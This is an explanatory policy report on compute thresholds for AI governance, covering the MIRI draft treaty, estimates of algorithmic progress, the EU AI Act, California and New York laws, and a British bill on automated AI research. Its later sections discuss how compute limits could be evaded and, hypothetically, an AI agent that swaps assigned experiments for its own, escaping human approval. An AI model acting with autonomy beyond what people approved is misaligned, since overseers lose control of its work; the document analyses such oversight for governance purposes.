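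Chips already in circulation are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

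At the speed MIRI assumes, that container would reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months but would need more than 300 years to reach 10^27. A low limit may be safer in theory, but it is far harder to police, and anyone who prefers 10^24 to 10^27 has to explain how inspectors would find the containers.

Compute is not harmful in itself. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a trained system can do, but they settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe restrictions on large training runs as imprecise, since much of the danger is likely to come from post-training and from running models that already exist. They expect such restrictions to improve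 safety marginally. Compute is less closely tied to harm than toxicity is, because a developer who finds a more efficient method can train an equally dangerous model with less compute.

Some AI researchers have recently proposed using pretraining loss, which is a closer measure of capability than compute. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so a lower loss means better predictions. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

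In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One difficulty for a treaty is that loss, by definition, does not reflect reinforcement learning, the reward-based post-training that DeepSeek used for R1. A developer could therefore build a much more capable system without changing the loss. A FLOP count would at least include the compute used for that training.

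### Signs that the limit is wrong

A limit that is too low will catch specialised scientific models. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from DNA sequences and can't hold a conversation. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, each of which counts as a token. The formula gives 2.2×10^24 FLOP, more than twice the limit in the MIRI ban.

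The draft's exemptions for narrow work could also cover self-driving vehicles, but the United States or China could veto any exemption. Many requests for exemptions from biologists and car makers would suggest that the compute limit was too low. However, officials could not approve every narrow system. Aguirre says that an expert virology system, for example, probably deserves stricter scrutiny even if it can do nothing else.

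Someone could also produce a dangerous model while staying under the limit. Post-training R1 takes 6 × 37 billion FLOP per token, so a run of 10^22 FLOP covers 45 billion tokens. A criminal group could train R1 on that many tokens about breaking into computers without crossing the monitoring threshold, and would probably need far fewer.

The MIRI draft calls for testing models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which might reveal that the ban's compute threshold is too high. It doesn't require reports or tests for runs below 10^22 FLOP, so if the criminals' model were dangerous, the authorities might well learn of it only after an attack.

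## How a compute limit loses its grip over time

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a limit fixed at 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models every year. This improvement, called algorithmic progress, comes from new model designs, better training data and better training methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability.

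### How fast the requirement falls

If methods improve g-fold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability after t years is

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the compute needed today. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and a treaty bans runs above 10^24. Developers can reach that capability legally once the requirement has fallen 100-fold. Setting g^t equal to 100 gives t = log 100 / log g, which is about 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if g is 6.

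Better methods also help people who ignore the treaty. A group with 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, would need about 200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If g is 6, the group could wait 3.3 years for better methods and then train an equally capable model in about six and a half months. It would have to learn of those methods, but AI research spreads easily through papers, leaks and people who change jobs.

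### Why estimates of g disagree

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) tracked how much compute developers needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet reached in 2012 at recognising objects in photographs. By 2019, they needed 44 times less, so g was about 1.7 per year.

For language models, the standard historical estimate is that the compute needed for a given accuracy fell by a factor of about 3 each year, halving about every eight months. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They started with an equation that predicts a model's errors on text from its number of parameters and amount of training data, then added terms for the year of publication to capture how much better models with the same parameters and data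 performed in later years.

Predicting text is only part of what current models do, and the data end before developers began training models to reason at length. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. No single benchmark can measure progress for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near the maximum. But many models had been tested on several benchmarks, so the researchers could put all the results on one scale, with a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each benchmark.

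They then separated the effect of compute from that of better methods:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family shared the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

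That figure is very uncertain. The first two Llama families imply g values of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. When they followed the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9.

An online analysis, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives the highest of these estimates. It measures how quickly later developers match a capability that someone has already reached. One critic replied that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, inflated the estimate because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Another participant pointed out that the compute needed still fell 16- to 26-fold a year at capability levels that didn't include those two models, though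 later developers may also have tuned their models to the tests. At g = 60, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP would come under a 10^24 limit in about 13 months. The catch-up rate matters to a drafter even if inefficient first attempts raise it, because when one company builds something dangerous inefficiently, a more efficient one may soon repeat it under the limit.

All these calculations assume that g is the same for small and large training runs, but it probably isn't. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17, according to experiments described in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some innovations even make small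 runs worse. A g measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how quickly a hidden cluster catches up. A treaty that stopped large runs would also make it harder to discover methods that only work at scale. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test how much g varies with size.

### What Anthropic's figures add

In March 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by the software developer Willison (2025). But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 also stayed below that level, Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed in December. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities and that outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute. A limit of 10^26 FLOP probably looked generous but meaningful in 2025, yet it would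 not have restricted most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The disclosure is better evidence about the level of compute than about g. Anthropic gave an upper bound rather than a figure for each model, so outsiders can't calculate a yearly rate from it. Nesov, in the thread started by backslashN, guesses that methods introduced in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If that guess is right, a model as good as Claude Fable 5.0 would now need about 10^26 FLOP instead of 3×10^26.

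Commenters in the same thread discussed what this means for Plan A, a proposal that would require developers to publish their algorithmic advances. backslashN had understood publication to be safe because monitors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit the advances. If strong models need less compute than the plan assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long.

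凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that relying on a 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic was discussing regulatory duties rather than a ban.

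### Gains that a pre-training limit does not count

A developer can also improve a model after pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A limit on pre-training alone would not cover this later training, and even a limit on total training compute would not cover some other sources of capability.

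One of these is distillation, which lets a small model benefit from the compute spent on a larger one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation for this reason. Their estimate of 6 may therefore be too low for a treaty that, like the MIRI draft, counts only the small model's own training.

Extra inference can also raise a model's capability. If someone has DeepSeek-R1 attempt a hard problem 1,000 times, at 20,000 tokens per attempt, and keeps the best answer, the model uses about 1.5×10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of its training compute, and none of it counts toward a training limit. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, warns that governments might have to monitor inference if longer running times made legal models dangerous. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he adds that if such inference took a great deal of compute, it might only be possible on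 large clusters that inspectors already watched.

### Keeping the limit up to date

A treaty could lower its limit on a fixed schedule, dividing it by g every year. Developers would know the rules in advance, and governments would not have to negotiate each reduction. But the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, or hidden chips would gradually become enough to break the limit. The table starts from the MIRI draft's figures and keeps out of reach the capabilities that take 10^24 FLOP to train today. In every row, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to run for about two years to reach the limit.

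| Years after start | Limit if g = 3 (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster if g = 3 | Limit if g = 6 (FLOP) | Largest unmonitored cluster if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 H100s | 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3×10^23 | 5.3 | 1.7×10^23 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^23 | 1.8 | 2.8×10^22 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^22 | 0.6 | 4.6×10^21 | 0.07 |

The last figure is less than the capacity of an ordinary home computer, and no inspectorate could monitor all of those. Long before the limit fell that low, it would also catch a growing number of scientific and commercial models. If a schedule for lowering the limit assumed a g of 3 and the true value was 6, the limit would be 32 times too high after five years. Overestimating g would instead outlaw harmless work.

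A technical body could change the limit when new evidence appeared, rather than on a schedule. Under the MIRI draft, states could adjust the thresholds after the agreement took effect, and Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say so that changes happen quickly. But a handful of governments, initially the United States and China, would then hold a great deal of power over everyone else's research, and either of those two could block a reduction that hurt its own companies.

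Quick updates matter more for a compute limit than they did for the chemical weapons schedules. Adding the Novichok agents to those schedules took 20 months from the first proposal to entry into force. If g is 6, the compute needed for a given capability falls about 20-fold in that time. A treaty that relied on a compute limit alone would also have no general purpose criterion to cover what the limit missed before it was updated.

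A technical body would also need to recognise an emergency. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised an alarm in an average of 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. Such an alarm might justify an investigation, but it would be a poor reason to shut down training runs automatically.

Legislators have struggled with this kind of delegation even within one American state. An early version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among several concessions to the bill's opponents. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have had a state agency set new thresholds from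 2027. Under the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the original definition would have stayed in force if the agency failed to act. In a treaty, that default would reward whoever wanted to delay. A safer default would lower the limit automatically unless the technical body voted to keep it.

Separate limits on post-training, such as the MIRI draft's 10^23 FLOP for existing models, stop a developer from indefinitely improving a large model that is already legal. But they burden companies that want to adapt a model to their own work, and like other compute limits, they weaken as post-training methods improve. They are also harder to enforce, because much of reinforcement learning consists of the model generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference.

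*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests slowing the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently join a larger training run. This would hinder a huge pre-training run more than it would hinder post-training. At the speed MIRI assumes, one group of 128 H100s could perform 10^23 FLOP in nine days.

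The most drastic remedy is to replace the compute limit with capability tests. McCandlish wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a run. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. A test result would still be meaningful if training became cheaper, but tests go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Tests also cannot stop a run before it starts, as a compute limit can.

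### How long governments keep the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to later. In Barnett's account, a training limit works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit remain harmless. Algorithmic progress undermines both conditions, and Barnett classes it as almost impossible to reverse. Collecting scattered chips would be difficult but possible in principle, whereas governments could not make researchers forget a more efficient method.

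A dangerous model, once trained, would be almost as hard to undo. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but it could run on a few. Its developer also couldn't prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. If the model could automate AI research, it might also speed up algorithmic progress. Barnett therefore thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research as well as training.

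*The Closing Window* gives no date by which governments must act. Barnett argues that there is no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows a model's capabilities until someone trains it. The wide range of estimates for g supports that caution, but it is also consistent with governments having many years left.

Barnett recommends acting early with measures short of a halt, including tracking AI chips, keeping their manufacture concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor their use. These would cost much less than stopping development today, but they would not slow algorithmic progress. A government that adopted them and put off a compute limit would therefore have to set the limit lower when it imposed one.

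## How domestic laws define the models they cover

Laws in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea include compute thresholds. A developer that crosses one must assess risks, publish documents or report accidents. The EU also bans some uses of AI, but none of these laws forbids a training run. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

A threshold that only triggers scrutiny can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, because the developer of a harmless model it covers just has to pay for some tests and lawyers. A ban that covered the same model would prevent anyone from using it.

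### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models that carry what the act calls "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission (the EU's executive), assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

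The act gives no figure for the lower level, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. What the model can do overrides the figure, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP would be. Evo 2, the DNA model that the MIRI ban would cover, would presumably fall outside these rules because it doesn't generate language, images or video.

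The act itself sets the figure for the higher level. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk group.

The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the act has a remedy for both errors. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify officials once its model reaches the threshold or it learns that the model will. When it does so, the provider can argue that its model does not belong in the group. The guidelines make this hard by requiring the provider to show, for instance with benchmark results, that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission holds that a model with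 safeguards still poses the risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The presumption does not cover DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with about 4×10^24 FLOP, but the Commission could still designate it.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore prohibit a model that crosses an EU compute threshold, but only after officials have examined that model.

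When EU legislators settled on a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost the only model above it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) said that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Outside counts are rough because many companies don't publish their training compute. The list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish should be more reliable, though it depends on the companies' own estimates.

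### From a presidential order to state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. According to Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), no publicly known model had reached the general threshold by April 2024, but one appeared to have passed the biological one. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

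California's SB 1047 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and added the condition that training cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, recounts his objection that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 figure and drops the cost test. In AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a short report when they release the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident puts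 somebody in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million and raised it in response to objections, according to the California State Assembly.

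By this definition, most of Anthropic's 2026 models are not frontier models.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered a distilled model if the compute to train it cost more than $5 million, according to a note on JD Supra. California's law has no explicit rule on distillation. A 2026 amendment brought the RAISE Act's coverage into line with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

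South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The first decree set it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and added criteria for how advanced and how risky a system is.

| Law | Compute trigger (FLOP) | Money test | Fine-tuned models | Who can change the figure | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25, open to challenge; or designation | None | Fine-tuning counts; another firm takes on duties if it adds over a third of the original compute | Commission | Risk assessment, incident reports, possible recall |
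| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500m for heavier duties | Fine-tuning counts | Legislature | Published plans and reports, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Legislature | Much the same as California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, plus other criteria | None for these duties | Total is cumulative | Government, by decree | Risk assessment, incident monitoring |
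| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | No specific rule | Commerce Department | Notice to government, shared test results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100m | A new covered model above 3×10^25 of fine-tuning | State agency, from 2027 | Safety plan, means of shutdown, audits |

### What counts toward the total

On synthetic data, the EU guidelines fall between the MIRI draft and Aguirre's proposal. If a company uses a model to generate private training data, the compute used to generate it counts toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The company does not have to count the compute used for synthetic text that is already public, for failed experiments, or for training a larger model that the new one imitates.

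The company in the earlier example uses 5×10^23 FLOP to train a small model to imitate DeepSeek-R1. If R1 generates 100 billion tokens for that training, at about 7.4×10^10 FLOP each, the EU method adds 7.4×10^21 FLOP, or 1.5%. Aguirre's method adds all the compute used to train R1, which raises the total ninefold. The EU method leaves the distillation loophole almost fully open, but it is far easier to apply because the company only has to know how much compute it used itself.

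The rule on fine-tuning is also mild. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes legally responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For R1, that is about 1.3×10^24 FLOP, or 13 times what the MIRI draft would allow for post-training an existing model. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach that level. The threshold is a sensible way to decide which company should complete the required paperwork, but a criminal group that used 10^22 FLOP to train R1 on hacking would fall far below it.

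Providers are also allowed an error of up to 30% of their estimate. A company that reports 8×10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04×10^25, which is over the threshold, and its estimate would still be acceptable. This margin hardly matters when the consequence of crossing the threshold is a report. Under a ban with the same margin, drafters would have to set the legal limit about a quarter below the level they wanted to prevent.

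### Pressure to raise the threshold

France and Germany pressed for a higher EU compute limit to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Algorithmic progress, however, is a reason to lower such a limit every year.

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2023 can drop out of the group as better ones appear. California's officials likewise have to consider whether the state's definition still describes models at the frontier. A shifting definition makes sense for a regulator with limited staff who wants to watch the newest systems. It would be a mistake in a ban, because a model that can help someone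 make a weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor releases a better one.

The European experience also suggests that making a threshold easy to change isn't enough to keep it current. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update in April. The July text of Article 51 has the old number. California's procedure is slower. From 2027, its Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

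Article 51 lists more efficient hardware among the reasons for changing the threshold. Heim calls this somewhat misplaced, since cheaper chips don't improve the model that 10^25 FLOP can produce. Cheaper chips would still matter to a treaty, because they let more people reach a banned level of compute in secret.

### Compute as a filter

Heim argues that a compute threshold should trigger further evaluation of a model, not determine by itself which rules apply. Heim later developed the argument with Leonie Koessler. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that the Institute for Law & AI republished, likewise describes the threshold as a filter. Regulators would use compute to identify models that might be dangerous, then test them before deciding what to do.

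The article's main reason is that training compute predicts a model's errors in predicting text much better than it predicts useful skills. As compute grows, the errors fall fairly smoothly, but useful skills can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, could barely do arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. The article argues that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

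Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the American firm Cravath, are more critical. They accept that companies need a clear rule but think FLOP are a poor basis for one, because any threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They also expect a threshold to push developers towards designs that need less compute. That push would be much stronger under a ban, because a company under SB 53 can train a bigger model and file the reports, whereas a company under the MIRI limit could improve its models only by finding more efficient methods. A ban could therefore speed up the algorithmic progress that weakens it, unless it also restricted research.

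The case for a filter counts against a treaty ban only if the steps after the filter work. Somebody has to test the model, recognise the danger and act before the model causes harm or a thief copies it. If that works, a filter is clearly better than a ban because it still allows harmless large models. Scher and colleagues doubt that it will work for the most capable systems, and the Hugging Face incident is a good reason for doubt because that failure happened during testing.

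The filter argument is strong against anyone who thinks that 10^24 FLOP separates dangerous models from safe ones, but weaker against a drafter who admits that most of the forbidden runs would be harmless and forbids them anyway because nobody can reliably identify the dangerous ones in time. Most of the advantages Heim lists also apply to a ban. For example, outsiders may be able to verify compute without learning trade secrets, and using less of it usually makes a model weaker. The MIRI draft uses one compute threshold to trigger supervision and a higher one to ban training runs.

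The United States already bases one prohibition on training compute. Since January 2025, the Treasury has banned certain investments in Chinese companies' AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 FLOP if the training data is mainly biological. Investors must notify the Treasury of certain deals involving systems above 10^23 FLOP, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain. If the ban wrongly covers a system, an investor loses a deal, but the Chinese company can still train its model with other funding.

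### What a treaty can borrow

The most useful provision for a treaty to copy is probably the power to designate a model as covered even if it falls below the threshold, which would let a treaty body deal with a dangerous small model without lowering the limit for everyone. A lower threshold for biological data is also worth copying, since it would cover some of the specialised systems that worry Aguirre. A treaty could also follow the EU guidelines and count every operation equally whatever the number format, which is simpler than MIRI's conversion rule.

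SB 53 also contains a good checklist for revising a definition. California's officials must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer, which is what rival governments would care about most.

Tests based on revenue or training cost would not work in a treaty. A revenue test would miss military laboratories, which have no revenue, and start-ups, which can raise billions from investors before they sell anything. A training-cost test could treat the same amount of computation differently depending on how fast the chips run. At $1.80 an hour for an H100, the price that Heim assumes, 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million if the chips average 4×10^14 FLOP/s. At the faster 8-bit speed in MIRI's calculations, the same number of operations costs about $50 million, so a $100 million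 test would exempt it.

The EU's timing would not work for a ban either, because the act mainly covers models that companies place on the market. The Commission does include some internal uses, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that even a model they never release may fall under the act. The two-week deadline for giving notice is also too long. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can reach 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours, so a developer that began a run the day after planning it could finish before it had to tell anyone.

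The right to contest the presumption is harder to transfer to an international ban. In Europe, the Commission hears the provider's case, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final ruling on what the act means. No institution has that authority over the United States and China. A developer seeking an exemption from a ban would also have to show that a model is harmless before training it. The Commission accepts forecasts of a model's benchmark scores as part of a challenge and can later check them against the finished model, but inspectors enforcing a ban on training would have only the forecasts.

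## Banning techniques, architectures and automated AI research

A limit on training compute leaves developers free to look for methods that get more out of every FLOP, so the MIRI draft and the British bill also restrict some research. The MIRI draft restricts research on certain subjects, whoever does it, while the British bill targets AI research that AI systems carry out largely on their own. A newer debate is about whether companies should avoid architectures (network designs) that let a model reason in a form nobody can read.

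### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted covers four kinds of research:

- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed
- ways of spreading training across many sites outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
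- faster or more efficient chip designs

Advances in distributed training, chip efficiency and chip manufacturing would make inspections harder. If training worked well over ordinary internet connections, the owners of many small clusters could jointly carry out a training run that the treaty forbids in one building. A data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity, which makes it easier to hide. New manufacturing methods could allow chips to be made outside the few factories that inspectors can watch.

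A division of the treaty's technical body would sort all this research into "controlled" work, which states must monitor and open to review, and "banned" work, which they must prevent. The draft leaves open which of the four kinds belong in each category. States also could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. The wording is broad so that it covers, for example, a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it doesn't advance general AI abilities.

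Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research. First, steady algorithmic progress shrinks the cluster that inspectors have to find, until home computers become dangerous. Second, progress also comes in jumps, which might give the treaty body little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, researchers might succeed with something other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks that produces today's leading models. The drafters expect such methods to need far less compute, in which case counting chips would not help much. They therefore let the division extend the restrictions to other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI or older methods based on hand-written logic.

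### How inspectors would find forbidden research

The best evidence of restricted research would come from the training runs that inspectors already supervise, those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An idea may leave few traces until someone uses it in a run, but inspectors could then find a method in the code that is not on the approved list. This check would miss smaller runs and theoretical work that involves no run.

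An approved list would also reveal much less to anyone planning to break the treaty than a detailed list of banned training methods, which would show them what to try. Western governments kept Novichok agents off the chemical weapons schedules partly for a similar reason, fearing that listing them would show other countries what to make.

Inspectors would otherwise have to keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, monitor where they worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues also want to keep these researchers in paid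 work, and cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful jobs.

Tracking 5,000 people looks feasible for two superpowers, but tracking 70,000 would be far more intrusive. The drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach unnoticed. Tests of models from the monitored runs might eventually reveal that the ban was failing. If this year's models clearly beat last year's with the same compute, someone would probably have found better methods or data.

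### Automated research in the British bill

Section 6 of the draft that ControlAI published before the bill's introduction covers "precursor accelerants". These are scientific or technological objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible if someone achieved them. The home secretary must list automated AI research and development as a precursor accelerant, and can add other objectives with Parliament's approval.

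The draft defines automated research as the objective of enabling AI systems "acting with material autonomy" to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent". Its examples include choosing hypotheses, generating training data, designing rewards and designing chips. An AI system has material autonomy if it meets two conditions:

- It determines or materially influences the objectives, agenda, designs or methods of the research.
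- No person has specified or approved them in advance of "each material stage".

Both conditions must hold, so an AI system may influence research a great deal if a person signs off on every stage beforehand.

Suppose a researcher in London asks a coding assistant for a program that loads training data, then reads the result and runs it. The researcher specified the task, so nobody has committed an offence. The case is less clear if the assistant proposes a new training algorithm and the researcher accepts it without reading it. Elsewhere in the draft, the definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". Section 6 has no such rule, so accepting the algorithm unread might count as approval.

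Suppose the researcher designs 200 experiments, and an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) launches them, fixes crashes and tabulates the results. This is also legal, because a person chose the objective and the methods. But if the first 50 results are poor and the agent replaces the other 150 experiments with its own, the company may need someone's approval before the new ones start, depending on whether the change begins a new "material stage", which the draft does not define.

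An agent clearly has material autonomy if its only instruction is to make the next model better and it picks its own questions, using each answer to choose the next. The company could make the work legal by having people approve each stage. If it ran 1,000 such agents and each reached a new stage every two hours, its staff would face 12,000 decisions a day. At five minutes per decision, that would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Research would slow down, as the drafters presumably want, but managers would also be tempted to approve stages without reading about them.

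An inspector could compare the agents' logs with the record of approvals. Thousands of approvals a few seconds apart would suggest that nobody had read the work being approved. Inspectors with reasonable grounds for suspicion could enter business premises, copy records and operate the AI system. Operating it would show what it can do but not who approved its past work. The company keeps the logs, so an international version would need to prevent the company or its government from secretly altering them.

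The wording matters because the penalties are the same as for building superintelligence. An individual could face up to life in prison, and a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since the draft bans pursuing an objective, prosecutors would not have to prove that the research succeeded. But a company that only rents a research agent could argue that another firm had already done the "enabling". The subsection on material autonomy in the published text also mistakenly refers to itself instead of to the definition before it.

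### How much AI research AI already does

In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) reserve the term recursive self-improvement for AI that improves itself or its successor without human involvement. They think the industry has made substantial progress toward this but has not reached it. The British definition would apply earlier, because it requires only that AI do a substantial part of the research without a person's advance approval.

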